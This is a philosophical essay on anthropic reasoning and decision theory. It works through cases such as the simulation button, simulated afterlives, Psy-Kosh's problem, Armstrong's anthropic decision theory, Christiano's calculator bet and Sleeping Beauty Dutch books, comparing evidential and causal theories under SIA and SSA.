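The most natural reply is to blame EDT. In a 2026 discussion with Finnveden, in *Lukas Finnveden's Shortform*, one participant agreed that buying and copying is bad, but blamed the practice of choosing acts for the news they bring. A theory that evaluates each choice by what would happen if she made it doesn't recommend the plan, since the winning number would be the same either way. Another participant answered that he knew of no case where EDT leads to managing the news without this kind of reasoning about observers, so he blamed the combination of the two.

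Whether the smoking gene is such a case depends on the tickle defence, but even an evidential theorist who accepts that defence can't use it to dismiss the lottery case. No hidden cause produces both the agent's choice and the winning number, so there is no urge for her to notice. The correlation comes from the plan, which creates many people making her choice in the worlds where she wins.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) offers a reply for people who want to keep both EDT and SIA. The day before, when none of the future copies would share her state of mind, an evidential agent values the plan at $1 and can bind herself to give the $10. If she hasn't done so, DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to decide as though it were still yesterday. She should instead ask how likely the winning world is, given what she knows now, and what she would learn from her choice about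 the people who choose as she does. He concedes that managing the news this way is counterintuitive, but he thinks it is no worse than EDT's recommendations in cases like the smoking gene, which he is willing to accept.

DiGiovanni also argues that people shouldn't choose a rule for forming beliefs based on whether it suits their decision theory. Otherwise, someone unsure whether EDT or CDT is right would have to adjust her view of how many people exist to fit her view of how to choose. This is a good defence of SIA as a rule of belief, supported by the 91% of choosers who are right about the ticket. It is a weaker defence of the decision, because an agent who didn't think about the matter yesterday will still give up $10 for a plan that she would then have paid to avoid.

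An updateless agent doesn't need to have thought of it yesterday. She evaluates the plan with the probabilities she had before taking account of her own situation, finds it is worth $1, and gives the $10. Carlsmith recommends this to anyone troubled by conflicts between earlier and later choices, though he wants to keep SIA for the separate question of what to believe. Finnveden also thinks that an evidential agent should keep her prior and use her observations only to work out which people her choice is evidence about. But he has no complete and consistent set of prior probabilities to keep. He has to work them out as he goes, by learning and reasoning, and he doesn't know how to do that without also making the kind of update that leads to buying the ticket.

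## The simulation button: choosing whether copies of oneself exist

The lottery player planned to copy herself because the copies would exist only if she had won. An egoist may instead avoid making copies for fear of being one. *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a game that raises this fear. A woman sits at a computer with two buttons, "sim" and "not sim". If she presses "sim", the computer will simulate 1,000 exact copies of her, each facing what looks like the same computer and the same choice. The copies' computers pay out but never create more copies. Every player knows these rules, but none can tell whether she is the original.

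| | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Press "sim" | 1 | 0.2 |
| Press "not sim" | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Each player cares only about her own payoff. Since the players are identical and see the same things, they will all press the same button.

Whether the player is the original or a copy, she gets 0.1 more by pressing "sim". If a causal agent gives probability p to being the original, "sim" is worth 0.2 + 0.8p and "not sim" is worth 0.1 + 0.8p, so she presses "sim". An evidential agent reasons that if she presses "sim", there are 1,001 players and only one is the original, but if she presses "not sim", there are no copies and she must be the original.

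Sim: (1 × 1 + 1,000 × 0.2) / 1,001 = 201/1,001 ≈ 0.20

Not sim: 0.9

The payoff part of pressing "sim" is +0.1 and the membership part is about −0.80. SSA and SIA give the same result, because the number of players is fixed once an evidential egoist supposes that she presses a particular button. Even one copy would deter her, since "sim" would then be worth 0.6.

Both sides can claim that people who choose as they recommend do better. Suppose 1,000 originals press "sim" and get 1 each, while another 1,000 press "not sim" and get 0.9 each. If we count copies too, the average among those who press "sim" is only 0.20. It is so low because it includes a million copies, who would not have had more if the originals had refused, since they would not have existed. An egoist who wants to know how she can do better has little reason to care about that average.

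### What the original would choose in advance

The evening before the game, she knows that there is only one of her. If she could commit to a button then, "sim" would be worth 1 to her and "not sim" 0.9. An evidential agent would therefore commit to "sim" in the evening and want to break the commitment in the morning, just as Yudkowsky's ice-cream eater wanted to switch flavours after drinking the soda.

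When the original presses "sim", she raises her payoff by 0.1 and brings 1,000 people into existence. A copy who presses it only raises her own payoff by 0.1. The original has already pressed "sim" by the time a copy acts, so the copy can learn this from her own choice but cannot change it. If a copy pressed "not sim", she would take it as proof that she was the original, but she would receive a copy's payoff of 0.1. A commenter on *Simulation argument meets decision theory* compares pressing "sim" with erasing the strongest evidence of global warming from everyone's mind. People would expect a catastrophe less, but it would be just as likely to happen. Similarly, pressing lowers what a player expects to get only because it leaves her unsure who she is, so the commenter concludes that she should press.

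The same commenter notes that this reasoning assumes a person continues only in her original body. If she continues wherever her memories and character do, every copy is as much her future self as the woman at the real computer. She would then have an ordinary causal reason not to press, even the evening before, because pressing would probably leave her with 0.2.

Other commenters doubt that identical people can have different selfish goals, and suggest giving all the players one shared goal. If that goal is the sum of everyone's payoffs, "sim" yields 1 + 1,000 × 0.2 = 201, compared with 0.9 for not choosing it, so the choice is easy. The puzzle arises only if each player cares about their own payoff without knowing which player they are.

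In another version of the case in the post, the computer waits a year before running the copies. A player who presses "sim" should then be almost certain that the year has passed, and one who presses "not sim" should be certain that it hasn't. EDT thus lets the player treat the date as something she can choose, which is even harder to believe than that she can choose whether she is a copy.

If copies instead earn 0.2 for "not sim" and 0.1 for "sim", a causal agent faces an unstable decision like Paul's. If she expects to press "sim", she thinks she is a copy, who should refuse. If she expects to refuse, she thinks she is the original, who should press. She is indifferent when she is 50% confident of being a copy. If the players can randomise, a follower of SIA is indifferent when she expects to press "sim" with probability 0.1%, because a 0.1% chance of 1,000 copies means one copy on average.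 A follower of SSA is indifferent at about 50%.

### Building an afterlife

Civilisations may face a similar choice. In 2003, Bostrom argued that at least one of three claims is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run detailed simulations of people like us, almost none of those that can run such simulations run many of them, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. If the first two are false, simulated people with experiences like ours far outnumber unsimulated ones, and we have no obvious way to tell that we are unsimulated.

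Some people have used this as a reason to build simulations that look like our world, but whose inhabitants move on to a long and pleasant afterlife when they die, while their neighbours see an ordinary death. If we are the sort of civilisation that builds such simulations, an earlier civilisation may well have been one too, and we may be living in what it built. So working towards these simulations gives us reason to expect an afterlife for ourselves and for people who have already died.

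Supporters compare this to Calvinism. Calvinists believe that God decided whom to save before anyone was born and that nothing they do can change the decision. Many have still tried to live uprightly, taking an upright life as a sign that God chose them. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem may likewise build simulations as a sign that they live in one. Even a two-boxer can accept part of the argument. She thinks that building simulations can't affect her own fate, but if she knows that many people reason like one-boxers and want an afterlife, she should think it somewhat more likely that someone has already built one.

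One objection is that nothing we build can be the simulation we are in, and whether we are in one was settled before we made any plans. Supporters can accept this, because they treat our choice as evidence about what civilisations like ours tend to do, and some of those civilisations may have come before us. A critic can still ask how much we can infer about civilisations in general when we have only ever seen our own.

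The answer depends on what we believed beforehand. In a made-up example, either 90% of civilisations that face the choice decide to build ("common") or only 10% do ("rare"). We start with a credence of 50% in each. Each unsimulated civilisation that decides to build runs ten simulated ones, all with afterlives. Simulated civilisations face the same choice and decide to build at the same rate, but their simulators stop them before they can build. On average, there are nine simulated civilisations for every unsimulated one if building is common, and one if it is rare.

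| Credence | If we decide to build | If we decide not to build |
|---|---|---|
| Building is common | 90% | 10% |
| We are simulated, given that building is common | 90% | 90% |
| We are simulated, given that building is rare | 50% | 50% |
| We are simulated, overall | 86% | 54% |

Suppose an afterlife is worth 100 and deciding to build subtracts 5. An evidential agent values building at 81 and not building at 54. The difference of 27 is the sum of a payoff part of −5 and a membership part of +32. A causal agent counts only the −5, so she would build only for the sake of the people in the simulations. These figures assume SSA, with every civilisation counting equally. Under SIA, we would start more confident that building is common, and the overall figures would be 89% and 64%.

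If the two possible rates are 60% and 40% instead of 90% and 10%, deciding to build raises our credence that we are simulated only from 82.3% to 83.4%. That increase is worth about 1, which is less than the 5 we lose by building. If we already knew the rate, we would learn nothing more from our decision, and the membership part would be zero. Knowing the rate plays the same role here as noticing the urge to smoke does in the tickle defence.

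### Would running simulations show that we are simulated?

In this example, a civilisation that switched on its first simulation would learn that it was unsimulated and could no longer expect an afterlife. Thomas (2021) explains in *Simulation Expectation* why something similar can happen in more realistic cases.

Thomas is not a sceptic about simulation. In fact, he offers a new argument that we are probably simulated. Bostrom showed only that we probably are if simulated people greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, and he gave that condition a credence of only about one third. Thomas replaces the condition with a weaker one about expected numbers. If r is the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people whose evidence is like ours, then among worlds with a given r we are r times as likely to be simulated as not. Adding up over all values of r gives

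P(simulated) / P(unsimulated) ≥ E(r | unsimulated)

If we think that, assuming we are unsimulated, there is a 1% chance of a million simulated people for each unsimulated one, then the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is at least 10,000, and the odds that we are simulated are at least 10,000 to 1. One can resist this conclusion by rejecting the 1% estimate. Anyone who accepts that people in worlds full of simulations are almost certainly simulated has a reason to think that, if she is unsimulated, her world is very unlikely to be full of simulations.

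Bostrom and the philosopher Preston Greene have claimed that someone who finds a secret laboratory running huge numbers of simulated worlds, or is about to run them herself, should become confident that she is simulated. Greene thinks this may matter for whether we should run them, at least under EDT. Thomas agrees that the discovery could make the expected ratio of simulated to non-simulated people high among people to whom the world broadly looks as it does to us. But the argument from that ratio works only if she has no other evidence about whether she is simulated, and the presence of simulations in her own world is such evidence.

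She therefore has to ask how likely this discovery would be if she were simulated and how likely it would be if she weren't. Thomas takes a point from Peter Lewis, who argued that most simulated worlds probably don't contain many simulations of their own. Suppose the ground-level world runs 100 simulated worlds, each of these runs 100 more, and those run none. Then 10,000 of the 10,101 worlds contain no simulations, and the ground level is one of the 101 that do.

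The effect of the discovery depends on what she believed before it. The table shows the results of the reasoning for three starting beliefs, with her credence divided evenly among the worlds in whichever arrangement is actual.

| Her belief before the discovery | Credence in being simulated before | Credence in being simulated after |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of the two layers | 99.99% | 99% |
| 50% two layers, 50% no simulations | 50% | 99% |
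| 50% a single layer of 100 worlds, 50% no simulations | 49.5% | 0% |

In the first row, her odds of being simulated fall from 10,100:1 to 100:1. Bostrom and Greene are right about someone in the second row. In the third row, the discovery proves she is at ground level.

Thomas adds that she may know only that some computers in a laboratory appear to be running simulations. That appearance may be about as likely in a simulated world as in an unsimulated one, in which case it is not evidence either way. She could also start again with a narrower reference class, limited to people whose worlds contain simulations or seem to. The expected ratio in that class need not be higher than the one she started with.

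Thomas notes that matters may be different if the simulations contain exact duplicates of the person who finds them. They do in the "sim" game, where each copy sees what the original sees. So his warning doesn't affect the calculation of 0.20 for pressing "sim", but it weakens the case for building an afterlife, whose inhabitants would be new people with their own evidence.

### Helping now or helping the far future

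Even if we can't change whether we are simulated, the possibility may affect what we should do. Some altruists think the far future matters far more than the present because it could contain many more minds. In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, Tomasik (2016) points out that many people who seem to live before that future may be in short simulations that end before it arrives. Their efforts to shape the far future would achieve nothing, but their help for the people and animals around them would still count.

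Tomasik does the calculation twice, first using CDT and SSA with a reference class of humans who think they are living on Earth before anyone colonises space. Let P be the probability of being a biological human on a real Earth, E the amount of conscious experience on Earth in the near term, and N the amount in the far future. T measures how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience, and D is a discount for the difficulty of influencing it reliably.

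Far-future help: P × N × T × D

Short-term help: E

In the second calculation, the agent thinks of herself as all her copies at once, because they all do what she does. If there are B biological copies and M simulated ones, the values are

Far-future help: B × N × T × D

Short-term help: (B + M) × E

The ratio between the two kinds of help is the same in both calculations, because B/(B + M) equals P. Tomasik models the second calculation on Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory and doesn't call it evidential, but an evidential agent who was certain that her copies would act as she does could reason the same way. Neither kind of help changes how many copies there are, so her choice is evidence only about what the other copies do.

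When N is very large, the ratio is roughly T × D / F, where F is the share of all conscious experience in the far future that belongs to simulated planets like ours. A bigger future is then no more important, because it also contains more simulations of the present. Tomasik guesses that T is 10,000, D is 1/1,000 and F is one in a million, which makes far-future help about 10 million times as valuable as short-term help. If nobody ran such simulations and the future held 10^30 times as much experience as the present, the same T and D would make it 10^31 times as valuable. He considers all the inputs very uncertain and thinks other reasonable guesses could favour the short term.

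The two methods give different answers when we are unsure whether the simulations exist. Suppose we keep the same numbers but give the simulations a probability of only 1%. A causal agent who uses SSA is then about 99% confident that she is biological, and far-future help is still about 10^31 times as valuable to her. For an agent who counts all her copies, the ratio is about 10^9, because if the simulations do exist, 10^24 copies help for every biological one. This is why Tomasik says that even a small credence in the simulations is enough for his argument. A causal agent can also reach 10^9 if she uses SIA, which makes her almost certain that she is one of the simulated copies, so the gap between the two methods comes from SSA, not from CDT.

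### A causal agent inside the prediction

The idea that one may be a simulation can also bring CDT closer to EDT. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might make his forecast by simulating the agent and watching what she does. If she can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulated one, she may be in a position to cause the predictor to fill the box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start from this case. If she gives each possibility a credence of 50%, taking one box beats taking both by

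0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, reaches the same figure but adds a condition. The simulated agent never gets to spend the money, so she has a reason to take one box only if she cares about the real agent. If she doesn't, she should decide as though she were real, and under CDT that means taking both boxes. Neal thinks it would be bizarre not to care about someone with nearly identical thoughts, especially when one might be that person. By stipulation, the players in the "sim" game lack this concern.

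Neal thinks near-perfect prediction of people would require simulating them, and he assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation would be conscious. If the predictor relies instead on statistical patterns among similar people, the agent has no reason to think she is simulated, so Neal recommends taking both boxes. He also shows that if the predictor runs several imperfect simulations, the agent may do best to choose at random.

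Cooper and colleagues also consider a predictor who is right only 75% of the time. The agent can suppose that he tosses a coin. On heads he fills the box at random, and on tails he simulates her and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. There is then one of her on heads and two on tails, which raises the same question as the Sleeping Beauty problem. If she is a "halfer", she keeps her credence in tails at 1/2 and gives herself a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. If she is a "thirder", which here amounts to following SIA, she raises her credence in tails to 2/3 and gives herself a 1/3 chance.

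With $1,000 in the transparent box, she takes one box either way, but with $400,000 the difference affects her choice. The best policy to choose in advance is still to take one box, which is worth $750,000 on average, compared with $650,000 for taking both.

Thirder: 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000 ≈ +$66,667 for one box

Halfer: 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000 = −$50,000 for one box

A causal agent therefore follows the best advance policy if she is a thirder, but not if she is a halfer. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that causal decision theory with thirding always permits the best advance policy when the only agents whose choices are correlated with hers are exact copies.

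Halfers can question whether CDT applies in such cases. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) points out that CDT normally applies when the relevant facts are already in the past, whereas if Beauty is asked on Monday, she hasn't yet made her Tuesday decision. But CDT depends on whether her act influences a fact, and a Monday choice that she will forget doesn't influence what she does on Tuesday. The objection therefore seems weak against the version of CDT that Cooper and colleagues use.

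### When the method works

Cooper and colleagues then ask whether an agent can treat every correlated agent or predictor as though it were simulating her. In their main example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank. Each can cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 0 if only Dorothea does, and 2 if neither does. Theodora takes a drug that erases her memory and decides twice, and she counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. She reasons much like Dorothea but is less decisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

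F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Dorothea gets exactly this formula if she imagines that, before each decision, Theodora runs three simulations of her, then with probability 5/6 does what most of them do, and otherwise does the opposite. With two decisions, there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. As a thirder, she should then be 6/7 confident that she is simulated, and she can apply CDT.

The best policy to choose in advance is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which is worth about 2.19. CDT permits this, since if Dorothea expects to follow the policy, she has no causal reason to depart from it. But CDT also permits always defecting, which is worth 2.08, and cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy and is worth only 1.68. If she expects always to defect, for instance, one simulated act of cooperation can't change the majority among three,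 so she has no causal reason to cooperate. The method therefore allows a causal agent to follow the best policy but doesn't guarantee that she will find it.

Some relationships between agents are too complicated to reproduce exactly with a fixed number of simulations. If small changes in Dorothea's probability of cooperating always lead to small changes in Theodora's, Dorothea can still approximate the relationship with a series of models that use more and more simulations. The best policies in those models approach the best policy in the real problem. If the relationship also has a slope at every point, she doesn't need simulations and can instead give more credence to being an agent whose behaviour responds more strongly to small changes in her own policy. The best advance policy is always among those that CDT then permits.

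The method can fail when the relationship jumps, as it would if a predictor treated even a tiny chance of taking both boxes like a certainty. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with a jump, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief lets a causal agent follow the best advance policy. They count a theory as reasonable, roughly, if it has the agent give some credence to being any exact copy of herself who might exist and none to being in a situation that can't arise. The method can also fail if more than a shared policy links an agent's choices on different occasions, for instance if Theodora's second decision tended to match her first for a reason other than her policy.

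A causal theorist may object that "best in advance" already means best by EDT's standard. If the predictor bases his forecast on the agent's DNA at birth, no commitment she makes later can cause him to fill the box, so a causal agent who plans ahead still plans to take both. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies. An agent has a reason to think she may be inside a simulation when the predictor simulates people, whatever that implies for her choice. But if he has only read her DNA, the main reason to think of herself as part of his forecast is that doing so would lead her to take one box, and a committed two-boxer will not accept that as evidence.

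## Ten deciders and a calculator: counting the same group twice

Dorothea and the players at the "sim" button had twins or copies to reckon with. Psy-Kosh's problem, which takes its name from a user of the forum LessWrong, produces a similar conflict with ten ordinary people who know exactly who they are. All ten want a charity to receive as much money as possible. An organiser puts them in separate rooms and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he picks one of them at random to be a "decider". If it lands tails, he picks nine. He tells each person whether she is a decider, but not how many others there are. Every decider then says "yea" or "nay". If the deciders disagree, the charity gets nothing, and if they agree, it gets these amounts:

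| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| "Yea" | $100 | $1,000 |
| "Nay" | $700 | $700 |

Before the toss, the ten can work out which answer they should all give.

Yea: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $550

Nay: $700

They agree on "nay" and go to their rooms. One of them then hears that she is a decider. She had one chance in ten of hearing this on heads and nine in ten on tails, so she now gives tails a probability of 90%. She also expects any other deciders to answer as she does.

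Yea: 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $910

Nay: $700

She wants to break the agreement, and so does every other decider, since they all have the same evidence and the same goal. If they all say "yea", the charity gets $550 on average, which is $150 less than if they had kept the agreement. They could have foreseen this before the toss, because they knew that at least one of them would become a decider and make this calculation.

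The 90% is correct. Suppose an outsider opens one of the ten doors at random and then answers for everybody. If she finds a decider, she should say "yea", which is then worth $910, and otherwise she should say "nay". This policy earns the charity $805 on average, which is $105 more than the best she could do without looking. Now suppose the organiser, who knows where the deciders are, always shows her a decider. He can do that whether the coin lands heads or tails, so she learns nothing about the coin and should say "nay". Each decider has the same evidence as the first outsider, but the deciders as a group are in the position of the second, because somebody hears that she is a decider however the coin lands.

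People who learn they are not deciders also gain evidence. They should be 90% confident of heads, which lowers their estimate of the expected value of "yea" to $190. Each person was equally likely to be a decider or not, so the two estimates, $910 and $190, average to $550, but only the deciders, whose evidence favors "yea", get to answer.

### Sharing the credit

In twenty games, ten with heads and ten with tails, there are ten deciders in the heads games and ninety in the tails games, so 90% of all deciders are right to expect tails. If they all say "yea", the charity receives 10 × $100 + 10 × $1,000 = $11,000. Yet the hundred deciders expect $910 each, or $91,000 in total. The totals differ because the nine deciders in each tails game all count the same $1,000.

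One remedy is for each decider to claim only her share of a joint donation, which on tails is a ninth.

Yea: 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000/9 = $110

Nay: 0.1 × $700 + 0.9 × $700/9 = $140

"Nay" again has the higher expected value, 140 to 110, which is the same ratio as 700 to 550. Learning that she was a decider multiplied her odds of tails by nine, and dividing the donation by nine cancels that factor.

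An evidential agent has trouble justifying the division. She evaluates "yea" by how much the charity gets given that she says it, and on tails it gets $1,000. A causal agent may not need to divide anything. If she expects the others to say "nay", her own "yea" would reduce the donation on tails to zero, so it is worth only 0.1 × $100 = $10. She can therefore keep to the agreement while being 90% confident of tails. But if she expects the others to say "yea", she should say it too, because "nay" is then worth only $70.

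The conflict also depends on who gets the money. Suppose the organiser pays each decider the amount in the table personally, and all ten people are selfish. In advance, "yea" is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × $100 + 0.5 × 0.9 × $1,000 = $455 to each of them, and "nay" is worth $350. They would agree on "yea" beforehand and still prefer it afterwards. On tails, the organiser now pays $1,000 to each of nine people, so counting it nine times is no longer a mistake.

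### Anthropic decision theory

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) tries to find the right decision from facts like these about who values what, without first settling what the agents should believe. His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and, after giving her a drug that makes her forget Monday, on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Halfers say 1/2, because she already knew that she would wake at least once and so has learned nothing. Thirders say 1/3, because if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times, only a third of the wakings would follow heads. Followers of SIA are thirders, and followers of SSA whose reference class contains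 only these wakings are halfers.

Armstrong asks instead what Beauty should pay for a coupon worth £1 on tails, if she can buy one each time she wakes. Suppose she wants only to raise money for some cause. On Sunday, she knows that whatever price x her later selves accept, they will pay it once on heads and twice on tails.

Expected gain: 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

She should therefore buy at any price below £2/3, as a thirder would be expected to. If she cares instead about the average gain of the selves who wake, the two purchases on tails count as one. Her expected gain is then 1/2 − x, so she should pay at most £1/2, like a halfer.

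Selfish agents are harder to analyze because selfishness can mean different things. In a variant of the case, the coin determines how many people exist. Tails produces both Beauty and another woman, Snow White, who thinks exactly as she does. Heads produces only one of them, with an even chance of either. The table shows how Beauty would value each outcome if everyone who exists buys a coupon at price x.

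| What Beauty cares about | Heads, only Beauty exists | Heads, only Snow White exists | Tails, both exist | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's total gain | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | £2/3 |
| Everyone's average gain | −x | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |
| Only the woman with her body | −x | 0 | 1 − x | £2/3 |
| Herself, or whoever exists in her place on heads | −x | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |

The last two rows both describe selfishness. In the third row, Beauty identifies herself by her body and doesn't care what happens in a world that contains only Snow White. In the fourth, she identifies herself by her mind, so a lone Snow White counts as her, but on tails she still puts herself before the other woman.

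Armstrong derives these prices from three principles. First, an agent can commit her future selves to a decision if they share her preferences and will remember the commitment. Second, how a situation came about doesn't matter if the agents, choices, probabilities and results are the same. Third, agents should decide the same way in any two situations where the same joint decisions are possible and have the same results. Identical copies can only make joint decisions in which they all do the same thing.

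To extend the theory to agents who are not identical, he defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. Two identical prisoners who believe they will choose alike both stay silent, which makes the belief true. If they believe they will choose differently, both confess, which makes the belief false. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory accepts any self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same. She then maximises her expected utility given that linking, using the probabilities that an outsider would assign to the possible worlds.

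Suppose, for instance, that each of Beauty's two selves has an independent 50% chance of valuing the coupon at 5 pence more because she likes its colour. They can still rely on deciding alike at prices below £2/3, where both would buy, and at prices more than 5 pence above that, where neither would. At prices in between, they can't, because even if both believed they would decide alike, a self who liked the colour would buy and one who didn't would refuse.

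In Psy-Kosh's problem, the deciders can adopt the linking that they will all give the same answer. Each decider then uses the outsider's 50% probability of tails, finds that "yea" is worth $550, and says "nay". She no longer has to divide the donation, because she never raised the probability of tails to 90%.

The theory also offers an explanation of why SSA's answers depend on the reference class. If Beauty cares about the average gain in a population that includes people who aren't betting, the most she will pay for each bet rises with the number of those people. It is £1/2 with none, about £0.57 with one and about £0.64 with eight, and it approaches £2/3 as the population grows. A larger reference class moves SSA's answers towards SIA's in the same way.

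Armstrong presents this as a practical proposal, not as the ideal theory of choice. He leaves open how agents with different goals could fairly divide the gains from cooperating. A causal theorist can also object that a linking resembles a promise that each agent would like the others to keep. The theory also doesn't determine how confident Beauty should be that the coin landed heads. Armstrong thinks this question may have no good answer, but Beauty can still wonder how the coin landed when she wakes, even if nobody offers her a coupon.

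### The calculator bet

In Psy-Kosh's problem, the coin changes how many people get to decide. Paul Christiano devised a case in which everyone decides, but the evidence people see varies. An agent thinks a mathematical statement X is as likely to be true as false. She checks it on a calculator that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, at random, and the calculator outputs "true". Someone offers her a bet that pays $1 if X is true and costs her $1,000 if it is false. She should now be 99% confident of X, so the bet's expected value is 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01. If she cares only about her own money, she declines.

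Now suppose she cares equally about everyone's winnings, and the universe is so large that N copies of her are checking X on their own calculators. The copies who see "true" have the same evidence as she does and will make the same choice.

| | X is true | X is false |
|---|---|---|
| Her credence after seeing "true" | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Copies who see "true" | 0.99N | 0.01N |
| Result for each copy who bets | +$1 | −$1,000 |

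An evidential agent multiplies down each column and adds the results.

Accept: 0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 = +$0.88N

She accepts a bet that loses money by any ordinary standard. Before anyone used a calculator, she would have valued this policy at 0.5 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.5 × 0.01N × $1,000, or about −$4.5N.

The calculator's answer enters the sum twice. It raises her credence in X from 50% to 99% in the first row, and it determines how many copies share her evidence in the second. Each step multiplies the odds by 99, so even odds become 9,801 to 1. She therefore bets as if she were 99.99% confident, and would accept the bet even if a false X cost her $9,800.

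Christiano keeps the second step. An agent who cares about all her copies, and who treats her choice as evidence about theirs, has to add up their winnings, and there are more of them to add up if X is true. Abandoning that step would mean abandoning EDT, so he gives up the first step instead. An evidential agent should begin with the probabilities she had before she looked at the calculator. Counting the copies who see "true" then gives her odds of 99 to 1. On his view, updating describes what happens inside this calculation, so she shouldn't also do it beforehand. He thinks the usual arguments for updating concern how people should bet, or how many observers would see what they see, and that neither kind shows that she should put updated beliefs into EDT.

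Christiano's proposal gives the right bet, but if the probability a decider starts with is her credence, she oddly remains undecided about X even after looking at a calculator that is 99% reliable. Christiano can reply that "belief" often means the odds at which someone would bet. In that sense she believes X with 99% confidence, and her belief is a result of the calculation rather than an input to it. But a selfish agent has to start from 99% to reach the same bet, so this reply makes the role of evidence depend on whom the agent cares about.

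The result also depends on which copies she thinks her choice is evidence about. Suppose those who see "false" get the opposite bet, and she expects them to accept it if she accepts hers. Then N people bet regardless of whether X is true, and 99% of them win. Accepting is worth −$9.01N in both columns, so she declines whether or not she has updated. She makes the wrong choice in the original version because more people make her choice if X is true than if it is false.

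### A certain loss for Sleeping Beauty

The philosopher Rachael Briggs used the double counting to construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable when each is offered but that together guarantee a loss. A bookie offers Beauty one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* gives the stakes, where ε is a very small sum of money.

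| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | $15 + 2ε | −$15 + ε |
| Bet at each waking | −$20 + ε | $5 + ε |
| Number of wakings | 1 | 2 |
| Total if she accepts every bet | −$5 + 3ε | −$5 + 3ε |

Sunday's bet has an expected value of 1.5ε, so she accepts it. Suppose she is a thirder and an evidential agent. When she wakes, she expects to make the same choice at both wakings if the coin landed tails, so she doubles what she would win in that case.

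Accept: 1/3 × (−$20 + ε) + 2/3 × 2 × ($5 + ε) = 5ε/3

This is slightly above zero, so she accepts again and loses $5 − 3ε whichever way the coin landed. A causal thirder would have refused the waking bet because she counts only the $5 + ε from the present waking, which makes the bet worth −$3.33 + ε. An evidential halfer would also have refused it because she gives tails a probability of only 1/2, which makes the bet worth −$5 + 1.5ε to her.

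The remaining case, a causal halfer, is vulnerable to a different Dutch book, which Christopher Hitchcock published in 2004. On Sunday the bookie offers her a bet in which she loses $15 on heads and wins $15 on tails. At each waking he offers her another, in which she wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. With small sums added to make each bet attractive, she accepts them all. On heads, she loses about $5. On tails, she wins $15 once and loses $10 twice, so she also loses about $5.

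Comparing the weights Beauty gives to a world in which she wakes n times explains this pattern. The table leaves out the coin's probability.

| | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 1 | n |
| Evidential | n | n² |

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a thirder multiplies the probability of a world by n, the number of times Beauty wakes in it, and an evidential agent multiplies the payoff by n. The bookie settles a bet at each waking, so the right weight is n, and Beauty gets it by making one of these adjustments but not both. The calculator bet also pays each copy separately, and an evidential agent who updates as a thirder does would count the number of bettors twice. In Psy-Kosh's problem and the case of the copied lottery winner, the charity receives a single sum however many people choose, so the right weight is 1 and multiplying by n even once is a mistake.

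A fair bookie can't use information that Beauty lacks. If he sold a thirder a bet on heads on Sunday and a bet on tails on Monday, but stayed away on Tuesday, he could guarantee that she lost money, but only because he knew which day it was. If she knew his plan, she could infer from his arrival that it was Monday, so her credence in heads would return to 1/2 and she would refuse the second bet. Hitchcock avoids this by having the bookie sleep and wake on Beauty's schedule, with the same loss of memory, and Briggs's bookie can do the same.

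Briggs also proved that causal thirders and evidential halfers are safe from every such Dutch book, provided that Beauty has the same information at every waking. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, study the same two combinations in a much wider class of problems, partly because a computer program may run in many places that don't share memories. For both combinations, the strategy that is best in advance is always stable, meaning that the agent wouldn't want to depart from it once the game had begun. Finding that strategy is NP-hard, so no fast method can find it in every case unless P equals NP. In their definition of stability, an evidential agent who considers changing her choice assumes that she would make the same change wherever she had exactly the same information, and nowhere else.

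### White, black and grey rooms

Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, rejects that "nowhere else". In his version, the experimenters wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, and she again forgets the first waking. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour from Monday's.

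Before the experiment, a bookie sells her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a second bet, which costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey. The four columns are equally likely.

| Monday's room, then Tuesday's | White, grey | White, black | Black, white | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
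| Second bet on Monday | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
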